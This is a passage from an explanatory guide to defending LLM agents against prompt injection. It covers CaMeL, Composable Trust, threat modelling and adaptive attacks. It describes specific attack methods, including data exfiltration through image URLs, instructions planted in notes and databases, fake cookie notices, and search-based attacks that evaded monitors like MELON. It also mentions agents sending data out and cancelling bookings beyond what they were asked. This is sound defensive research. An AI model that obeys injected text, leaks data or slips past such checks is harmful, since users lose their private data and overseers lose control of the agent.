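Another rule is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, untrusted content and external communication all at once, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. A data thief needs something to steal, a way in and a way out, so the shop can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three.

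| The chatbot can't ... | It can still ... | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| see private data | read reviews and send email | Customers can't ask about their orders |
| read strangers' text | look up orders and send email | Customers can't ask what reviewers thought |
| send anything out | look up orders and read reviews | The chatbot can only answer in the chat window |

The last design is the easiest to get wrong. For example, if the chat window loads pictures automatically, the chatbot can put a customer's address in the URL of a picture on the attacker's server, and the request for the picture will send that address to the attacker.

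The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no private data can still delete files or make unwanted purchases. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", described in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025), widens the third item to include any action that changes something. Under the rule, an agent may have two of the three abilities in one session, but needs human supervision if it has all three.

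Many assistants that people want need all three. An email assistant, for example, handles private messages, many from strangers, and sends replies. Its designers need a way to allow this combination while keeping the strangers' text from influencing the assistant's decisions.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison proposed one such method, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. It uses two language models. The first, here called the planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. The second, here called the reader, processes the untrusted text but has no tools. When the reader summarises an email, the surrounding software stores the summary under a label, and the planner can issue a command such as "display summary 1" without receiving the summary itself.

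In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner has the reader find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant will send the document there even though its plan hasn't changed.

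CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, fills the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. It would handle the request about Bob as follows.

**1. The planner writes a program.** It sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. The program might look like this:

```
notes    = get_notes("last meeting")
address  = reader("find Bob's email address", notes)
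name     = reader("find the document Bob wanted", notes)
document = get_file(name)
send(document, to=address)
```

**2. An interpreter fetches the notes.** The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program line by line. It tags the notes with their source and who may read them.

**3. The reader extracts the address and the name.** It can return only a value in the format the program specifies, such as an email address. The interpreter gives both values the tags of the notes they came from.

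**4. The interpreter fetches the document** and tags it as well.

**5. The interpreter checks a policy before sending.** The policy is a rule written in code, such as "send documents only to trusted recipients". The address came from the notes, which somebody may have altered. If the address matches one the user already trusts, the interpreter sends the document. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve the message.

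An injection can therefore change the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, but can't send new instructions to the planner. An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

| What the attacker writes in the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to email every file to an outsider | The reader may obey, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that emails every file |
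| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The address is not a trusted one, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything |
| The name of a different document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document, and the policy allows it |

All this depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the email reaches the planner.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

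CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but researchers disagree about how many ordinary tasks it can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on these tasks as comparable to other systems'. Later tests by researchers with rival designs found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, while Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with two models, with its policies switched on and off.

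| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) with each model |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 32 and 34 of 48 (67% and 71%) |

Switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers ran only 16 tasks, three times each. But the drop is large, and Garby and colleagues report a similar one for another system with comparable policies.

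With the policies off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, but this result probably overstates how safe CaMeL is without them. Garby and colleagues explain part of the result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the program for the user's task would never use. If the user asks for a summary of recent payments, for example, the program contains no step that sends money. Writing the program first is usually enough to stop these attacks. The policies matter for the other 47, where the program already contains a step that the attacker could misuse. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would concentrate on those 47 combinations.

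Writing the plan first can also fail when the task is to follow instructions the planner hasn't seen. In one banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file might contain, with a separate command for each tool. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could control all the tools. Two of the five successful attacks happened this way.

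Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with one of the models used for CaMeL, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Randori's planner can specify which untrusted data the program may act on, but must do so before any of that data reaches the agent. This exception makes more tasks possible, but both successful attacks relied on it.

### Gaps in the policies

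Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, and says that he has trouble with such rules himself after two decades in the field. Asking users for approval can also fail, because someone who sees "Really send this email?" 30 times a day may start clicking "yes" without reading. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while tired from jet lag.

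Policies that are sensible individually can also be unsafe together. *SoK* (2026) lists this problem among CaMeL's limitations. Suppose one policy allows an agent to copy meeting notes to a shared folder, and another allows it to email that folder's contents to a supplier. If the notes lose their tags in the folder, the agent can send them to the supplier without breaking either policy.

CaMeL's tracking of data also has gaps. If a program sends an email only when a secret bank balance is high, even a blank email reveals something about the balance. CaMeL blocks a program that does this directly, but Garby and colleagues found a way around the block. A program can start with a public note that reads "rich" and erase it if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the erasing step doesn't run, so the interpreter never marks the note as secret, and a later step can send an email that depends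 on it.

CaMeL has a second leak in the way it retries after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and 20 such facts are enough to identify one balance among about a million (2^20). The software that handles retries is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data.

An attacker can't normally choose the program that CaMeL's planner writes, so these leaks may seldom matter in practice. They matter more to the claim that CaMeL's guarantees are certain. Garby and colleagues based Randori on a small programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that the language's tracking has no gaps of this kind.

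### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL planner and reader. They told the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. That agent got the data from a database agent, wrote the summary and passed it to a messaging agent.

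The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated the text as data. But the first agent then included the text in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that sent the email.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, makes each agent send its instruction separately from any untrusted data, which the receiving planner can't read. Ordinary software enforces this separation, which works much like a parameterised query.

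They then tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and no policies. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because other researchers, using attacks that adapt to the target, have broken every leading model they tested.

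### Why fixed plans fail at some tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Giving each agent a separate CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the loss may continue to shrink as models get better at planning. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

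Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

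The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because so many different things can appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote programs that prepare for many possible screens, such as one with a cookie notice in the way. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

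A company may accept such losses for an agent that does a few routine jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend this compromise. Their designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Composable Trust

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tried to let a model read untrusted text without giving that text any authority. His system assigns each source a level of trust, with the operator's instructions highest, followed by the user's request, documents and web pages. Ordinary software sets the level based on the channel the text arrived through, so writing "this is from the operator" on a web page doesn't raise the page's level.

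If we number the levels from 4 (operator) to 1 (web), anything that combines several texts gets the lowest of their levels:

level of the combination = min(4, 3, 1) = 1

The software allows an action only if the texts that control it have a high enough level. If the action requires level 3, a user can authorise it, but text that derives partly from a web page cannot. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which a less trusted source could change the task or cause an action. A mathematical argument extends the result to inputs of any length.

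He made far fewer attempts to attack this part of the system. Attackers who adapted to the defence tried 12 times to get an unauthorised action and failed every time. Another eight tests produced no unauthorised action, but they checked the rules on prepared examples without running a model. Even if one attempt in five normally succeeded, all 12 would still fail about 7% of the time (0.8^12). The case for this part of the system therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the operator labels every source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the software.

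The proof also covers only actions, and an injection can still change what the model writes. To make this less likely, the model first rewrites each less trusted text as plain facts without commands, then answers the question using the rewritten texts, each labelled with its source. In tests with a version of Google's Gemma 4, this increased the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. The share fell to 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence. There were only 30 test cases for each type of attacker, so the true figure for adaptive attackers could be between 70% and 95%.

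Some of the remaining failures were odd rather than harmful. In one, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters and replied with a haiku, because the injected text contained an instruction to write one. The defence only slightly lowered the share of good answers on ordinary tasks, from 77% to 73%. Shkolnikov attacked his own system, which he says is only a minimum standard of testing, so he invites others to attack it too.

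### False information

These designs mostly keep a model from following instructions in a stranger's text. They do much less against false information. When Shkolnikov planted false facts in documents, his system kept them out of the answer in 82% of cases, up from 67%, but there were so few cases that the difference may be due to chance.

False information can also lead to harmful actions that the user's own plan allows. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this "branch steering". A planner might write, "If there is a cookie notice, click on it." An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent follows its plan, clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues suggest having a second model check what the first one sees, but they also devised an altered image meant to get past such a check.

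Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request for payment. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same attack in their own tests of CaMeL and considered it outside their threat model. A policy that forbids payments based on any file can prevent the attack, but it also stops the agent from paying genuine bills from files.

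People fall for false invoices too, and companies have long had rules to guard against them. The web shop could require every invoice to match an order it has placed, and could pay only into bank accounts already in its records. Ordinary software can enforce both rules whatever text the invoice contains, as long as the agent can't add orders or change the bank details.

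## A threat model of an AI agent, worked step by step

The web shop can write rules for invoices because it knows what a fraudulent one might look like. For an agent with wider duties, a team first has to work out what could go wrong, and it can do so in steps by following Shostack's four questions. This section applies them to an agent that reads an architect's mail, keeps her calendar and sends replies for her.

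### What the agent consists of

The agent program runs on a rented server. It fetches mail, puts it into the context of a language model hosted by another company, and carries out the model's tool calls. The tools search the mailbox, send messages, and read or change the calendar. In the diagram, each double arrow again stands for two data flows and each colon for a trust boundary.

```
Correspondents  <-- : -->  Mail service   <------->  Mailbox
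                           Mail service   <------->  Calendar
                           Mail service   <------->  Agent program
Architect       <-- : -->  Agent program  <-- : -->  Language model
```

Half of the 12 flows cross a boundary. Going through the diagram element by element, as for the web shop, gives 64 entries: 36 for the flows, 18 for the three processes, six for the two data stores and four for the two interactors.

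The calendar is less safe than it looks in the diagram. Her mail service adds invitations to it automatically, so strangers can write to it too. A stranger's email also crosses the boundary at the mail service and reaches the model unchanged. It therefore helps to label each arrow with who may have written the data it carries, which for the arrow into the model is anyone.

The architect's assets include her private mail, her calendar, the money she pays for each request to the model, and her reputation, since clients will believe the agent's messages come from her. They also include her other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email, so someone who can read her mail can take over those accounts.

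She also has to decide which attackers to plan for. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* summarises a five-level scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The architect might plan for the two lowest levels, which cover budgets of up to $10,000.

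### The model as asset, safeguard and threat actor

David Brauchler of NCC Group, a security company, gives a reason to draw the boundary between the program and the model, even though the architect chose the model herself. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), he observes that a model can be an asset, a safeguard (he writes "control") and a threat actor in the same system. Each role adds something to the architect's list.

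The model is an asset because it holds things worth stealing, such as secrets in its prompt. If the architect's standing instructions mention the lowest fee she will accept, a client can learn that fee by getting the agent to repeat its instructions. The client may not even need to see an answer. Brauchler describes "oracle attacks", in which an attacker learns a secret from a series of yes-or-no reactions. This agent's decision to accept or decline an invitation could be such a reaction. The simplest response is to keep the fee out of the prompt.

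If the architect tells the model to ignore instructions in emails and never to send contracts to strangers, the model is acting as a safeguard, and the list must include the possibility that it fails to obey. Brauchler accepts such instructions, and a second model that watches the first, as extra layers of defence, but considers both too weak to be the main one. In his example, a model decides when conditions in a factory are dangerous enough to stop production. He would keep the model but add ordinary checks that stop the machines under conditions already known to be dangerous.

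Treating the model as a threat actor means listing everything it could do with its tools, whatever the reason. It could send any email in the mailbox to anyone, or cancel every meeting. The team doesn't have to predict the wording of every prompt injection, and the list also covers plain mistakes, such as sending a contract to the wrong one of two clients called Alex. Brauchler's argument assumes only that attackers can influence the model and that its behaviour is inconsistent, so it applies even if the model has no bad aims.

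Brauchler concludes that a model should not have access to anything its designers wouldn't give a threat actor. Taken literally, this rules out the architect's mail agent, because she wouldn't let a threat actor read her mail. He concedes that the safest model, which only takes in text and returns an answer, is of limited use. Since the architect's model has to read her mail, most of the limits must apply to what it can send or change.

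### Threats and responses

The table gives one threat from each STRIDE category and a response that the agent program can enforce whatever the model writes.

| Threat | For the mail agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger emails the agent in the architect's name and asks for a contract | The program accepts instructions only from her logged-in app |
| Tampering | An email gets the agent to move a meeting with a client | The program asks her before changing a meeting that involves other people |
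| Repudiation | A client holds her to a price, and she can't tell whether she or the agent offered it | The program logs each message it sends and the emails the model had read |
| Information disclosure | The agent sends a rival her bid for a project | The program sends only to addresses she has approved |
| Denial of service | Someone sends 50,000 emails, and she pays for the model to read them | The program stops at a daily spending limit |
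| Elevation of privilege | A stranger, who should only be able to write to her, gets the agent to search her mailbox | The program allows no searches while a stranger's email is in the context |

Some of these responses make the agent less useful. With the last one, the agent can't look up earlier correspondence when it answers a new client. With the list of approved addresses, replies to new clients have to wait for her. She could accept smaller risks, such as a stranger blocking an hour of her calendar with a fake meeting. She could eliminate another risk by having the program hide password-reset emails from the model.

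Prompt injection has no row of its own because STRIDE sorts threats by their effects, and one injected instruction can have several. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) argues that STRIDE was designed for predictable software and doesn't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, but still uses the six categories to classify 38 threats to the connectors between models and tools. The categories help the architect list what an injection could do, but she needs another method to work out how it would happen.

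### An attack tree with probabilities

An attack tree can show how private mail might leave the account. Each figure here is an illustrative probability for one month.

- Private mail leaves the account
  - The agent sends it to an attacker (all three are necessary)
    - Hostile mail arrives: 0.9
    - The agent obeys it: 0.05
    - The agent can send to the attacker: 1.0, because sending is unrestricted
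  - A thief logs in with a stolen password: 0.02

For the agent's branch, we multiply:

0.9 × 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.045

This is about one leak every 22 months. If the program sends only to approved addresses, the attacker needs another way to receive the mail, such as control of an approved client's account. Suppose this lowers the last factor to 0.1:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045

Now the agent leaks mail about once in 18 years. The monthly chance that mail leaks by either branch falls by a smaller proportion, from 6.4% to 2.4%, because the limit doesn't prevent leaks through stolen passwords. Improving the agent further would hardly reduce that chance until the architect has made her login safer.

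The figures are uncertain, especially the 0.05. The architect might take it from a test in which the agent obeyed 10 of 200 hostile emails. But that would be a rate per email. If ten such emails arrive in a month, the chance that the agent obeys at least one is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The test emails may also be cruder than those of an attacker who has studied the agent, and the rate may change whenever the developer updates the model.

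Multiplying is also only correct if each factor is the probability *given that the earlier steps have happened*. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled. The agent obeys half of the skilled attackers' emails and none of the others', which still gives 0.05 overall. Skilled attackers always get round the recipient limit and the others never do, which gives 0.1 overall. The chance of a leak is then

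0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.045

and the limit has achieved nothing. This is an extreme case, but some dependence is likely, since an attacker who can write an email that the agent obeys will probably also look for an approved account to send the mail to. The 0.0045 is therefore better read as the most the limit could achieve than as a forecast.

### MATRA's ratings

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) uses three levels (low, moderate and high) instead of precise probabilities. The method starts with a data-flow diagram and a list of assets. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be if each plausible attacker, or an accident, compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. For each serious outcome, the analyst builds an attack tree with the outcome at the top. The next level lists the objectives that must all be met, such as manipulating the model and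 getting data out, and the levels below show the routes to each objective.

The analyst rates each route by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill it requires, then considering the safeguards in its way. The ratings combine as follows, with low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3:

likelihood of an objective = the highest rating among its routes

likelihood of the outcome = the lowest rating among its objectives

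risk = likelihood × impact

Van hamme and colleagues applied this to an imagined but realistic developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses the agent OpenClaw. The agent answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer and can query the live database. It receives instructions through Telegram, a messaging app. Eight of the nine harmful outcomes the researchers identified had a high impact.

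| Outcome | Cause | Added safeguards | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks | A malicious customer | A sandbox that cuts commands off from the network | 9 | 9 |
| Customers' data leaks | A malicious customer | The sandbox, approved recipients only, and removal of links that carry data | 9 | 3 |
| Heavy queries stop the platform | A competitor | Limits on the time and cost of queries | 9 | 3 |
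| The agent corrupts bookings | An accident | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, didn't lower the risk of a data leak because the email tool ran outside it. Telegram also loaded pictures automatically, so the agent could leak data by putting it in a picture's address, as the web shop's chatbot could. Blocking one route doesn't change the rating while another remains wide open. The architect's tree has the same gap. If her app loads pictures in the agent's answers, mail can leak without the agent sending any email, and the recipient limit won't stop it.

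The bookings could be corrupted without an attacker. In this scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels every booking that old. Read-only access would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task. Van hamme and colleagues instead suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

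The scores come from the researchers' judgement, not from attacks on a running agent. They are also coarse, because a high-impact outcome can't score below 3 whether its chance is one in fifty or one in a million. Taking only the highest-rated route also ignores the combined risk of several moderate ones. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend examining all feasible routes as well as the easiest. Even so, readers can use the ratings to see why a particular safeguard helps or doesn't, and can change any rating they disagree with and recalculate.

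### Checking the result against catalogues

Part of answering the fourth question, whether the team has done a good job, is testing the agent. A tester can ask it to email an address that isn't on the approved list. The tester should also have it add an outsider to a calendar event, because many mail services then email that guest the event's description. If the recipient limit covers only the email tool, the agent can leak the contents of private mail through an invitation.

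Teams compare their lists of threats with published catalogues, because testing won't reveal a threat that nobody has thought of. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, records attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it), with case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

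ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The grades can help the architect decide what to deal with first, but they aren't probabilities. MITRE has also used the catalogue to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw and look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, 2026). A safeguard against one of these techniques can stop several attacks at once.

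The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for relying on documented attacks, covering multi-agent systems incompletely, and not prescribing safeguards. MITRE has since added many techniques for attacking agents. ATLAS does list mitigations, but a team still has to decide which ones it needs.

OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists, publishes shorter lists, including a ranking of ten risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more access or freedom than its task requires (SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*).

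The architect should treat the ranking as the opinion of experienced people, not as a count of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that prompt injection kept first place despite a shortage of recorded cases, which OWASP's contributors attribute to a "defense effect". Successful defences could explain the shortage, but so could victims who never noticed an attack or attackers who seldom tried.

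OWASP's separate list of risks for agents (2025) begins with hijacked goals, misused tools and leaked credentials that let agents act beyond their intended scope. All three apply to the mail agent.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides a system into layers rather than listing attacks. No Starch Press describes seven: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. When the architect considers evaluation and observability, she might remember that her logs contain copies of private mail. At the agent ecosystem layer, she can ask what happens when a client's agent writes to hers. *ATAG* (2025) counts MAESTRO among frameworks that often favour high-level models over operational practice.

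| | What it gives the architect | What she still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Detailed techniques, graded by evidence, and real cases | Attacks nobody has documented, and which safeguards to choose |
| OWASP's list for language models | A short list of common weaknesses | How they combine in her agent |
| OWASP's list for agents | Risks from tools, permissions and credentials | Which of her tools and data each risk affects |
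| MAESTRO | Parts of the system that she may have overlooked | Specific attacks and tests |

She can't learn from any of the four how bad it would be if a rival read her bids. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure the gaps by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's work on agents scored highest overall, with 65.3% coverage. This is weak evidence, because a generative AI model drafted the threats and a single specialist did the first expert review. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers most of any one category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3%.

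### Whether threat modelling works

There is little good evidence that threat modelling reduces break-ins. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that practitioners in earlier research agreed that it makes products more secure, but these are opinions rather than measurements. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a qualitative case study of an organisation that introduced threat modelling, but one organisation's experience can't show how many incidents it would have had without it. The effect is also hard to measure because serious incidents are rare and companies that model threats probably take other precautions too.

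Researchers have more often measured how many threats a method finds. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two applications whose makers had deliberately built in 70 known flaws in total. They gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to Microsoft's STRIDE-based threat-modelling tool and to their own tool, which uses a language model. An expert then judged which flaws the resulting threats covered.

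Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws and missed all ten in an AI customer-support feature. The researchers' tool covered 65, including all ten. But for the larger application, that total combines results from two configurations with extra documentation. Without the extra documentation, the tool covered 53, which is a fairer comparison. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored perfectly. They also didn't test how many flaws a developer would have found without any threat modelling.

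An earlier industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), suggests how much a single team can miss. One team used STRIDE and another used a variant meant to produce a shorter list of threats. The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the other team found 13, but only six were the same. The other team found eight high-priority threats, and the STRIDE team found four of those. Only one team used each method, so the difference may be due more to the people than to the methods.

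The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. The team with the variant found six of the STRIDE team's 12 threats, or half. If it also found half of all the threats there were, the total was about

13 ÷ 0.5 = 26

Together the teams found 19, so about seven remained. The true number was probably higher, because both teams were likely to find the obvious threats, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. The architect can use the same method by asking a colleague to list threats separately before seeing hers. If the two lists have little in common, both have probably missed many threats.

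## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The architect could send her agent a prepared set of hostile emails and measure how often it obeys them. Many published tests of language models work the same way. The testers collect attacks that succeeded against earlier models and run them all against a new defence. But the people who wrote those attacks knew nothing about the new defence, and nobody revises the attacks that fail.

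A test that uses a fixed attack can make even an undefended model look secure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack text against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and it never succeeded. A program that revised its attacks in response to what the model did succeeded in 75% of the scenarios against the same model.

Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful over time. Once a list is public, developers can train their models and filters on it, and the resulting defence may recognise those attacks and few others. Such a defence is much less useful against attackers who adapt, because they can switch to attacks that aren't on the list.

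A list of single messages can even put models in the wrong order. Cisco's researchers tested 15 models with about 30,000 single messages and about 1,500 conversations in which the attacker kept trying. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates, among others:

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
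| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-message attacks slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 but did worse in conversations. Attacks on Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations than in single messages. That doesn't mean conversations are safer, because an attacker in a conversation could send the single message that works. The difference must come from which attacks Cisco used.

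### The experience with image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers had the same trouble years earlier. Nasr and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among those who used variations on simple, known attacks to break defences from leading conferences. The 2018 paper's title refers to the problem of "obfuscated gradients", in which a defence disrupts the gradients an attacker follows but doesn't remove the inputs that fool the classifier. The standard attack then fails, and the defence looks strong until someone finds another way to reach those inputs.

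Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many such defences, demonstrated how he broke one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The defence had appeared at a leading security conference, and its classifier labelled 92% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He reasoned that following the slope in the opposite direction might make the classifier less accurate. He changed one character in the code, so that the attack minimised the loss instead of maximising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

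The defenders noticed the strange rise and offered an explanation for it in their paper, but an attacker would have taken the rise as a sign that the attack was faulty.

Carlini says the best defences for image models have improved little since 2020, despite thousands of papers. He expects defences for language models to be harder to test. He can find out in two days whether an image defence works, because there is a standard attack and a clear definition of a mistake. He doesn't think anyone can test a language model defence that quickly. He accepts that text may be easier to defend than images, since there are far fewer possible inputs, but testers might not be able to tell whether a defence worked.

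### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

For *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
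2. Score each candidate by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of making candidates in the light of the scores, and start again.

The four kinds of attack differ mainly in how they make the candidates. Gradient attacks calculate which word pieces to replace. They are still unreliable for text, and the researchers used them on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the candidates, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more candidates like the successful ones. Search attacks keep a varied collection of earlier attempts and have a language model rewrite them. In the fourth kind, people write the attacks themselves.

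The table shows the best results of the automated attacks. The figures for filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| How the defence works | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | PromptGuard | 94% |
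| | Protect AI | 90% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, by contrast, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the prompting defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The MELON defence runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. A search for attacks that was given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against one model. When the researchers gave the search a full description of the defence, it found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

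Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate ones. The Protect AI filter already lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

The results are less uniform than the headline figure of 90% suggests. The researchers conclude that extra wording in the prompt adds no protection, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger search budget would close the gap, which is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario, but they didn't test a larger one.

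They also left out CaMeL and similar designs. Most of their attacks could not have worked against a plan written in advance. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends partly on untrusted data.

For the human attacks, the researchers held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every challenge. Contestants could watch the agent's actions, but they didn't know which defence it had, if any. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

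Automated attacks can also produce false successes. In tests of StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score with a trick that revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all the apparently successful attacks by hand.

### Reading an attack success rate

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts, of scenarios or of attackers, and these figures can differ widely. In the competition, at most 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded on each of the six models that ran it. Contestants still found 69 submissions that worked, and a real attacker may need only one.

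Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
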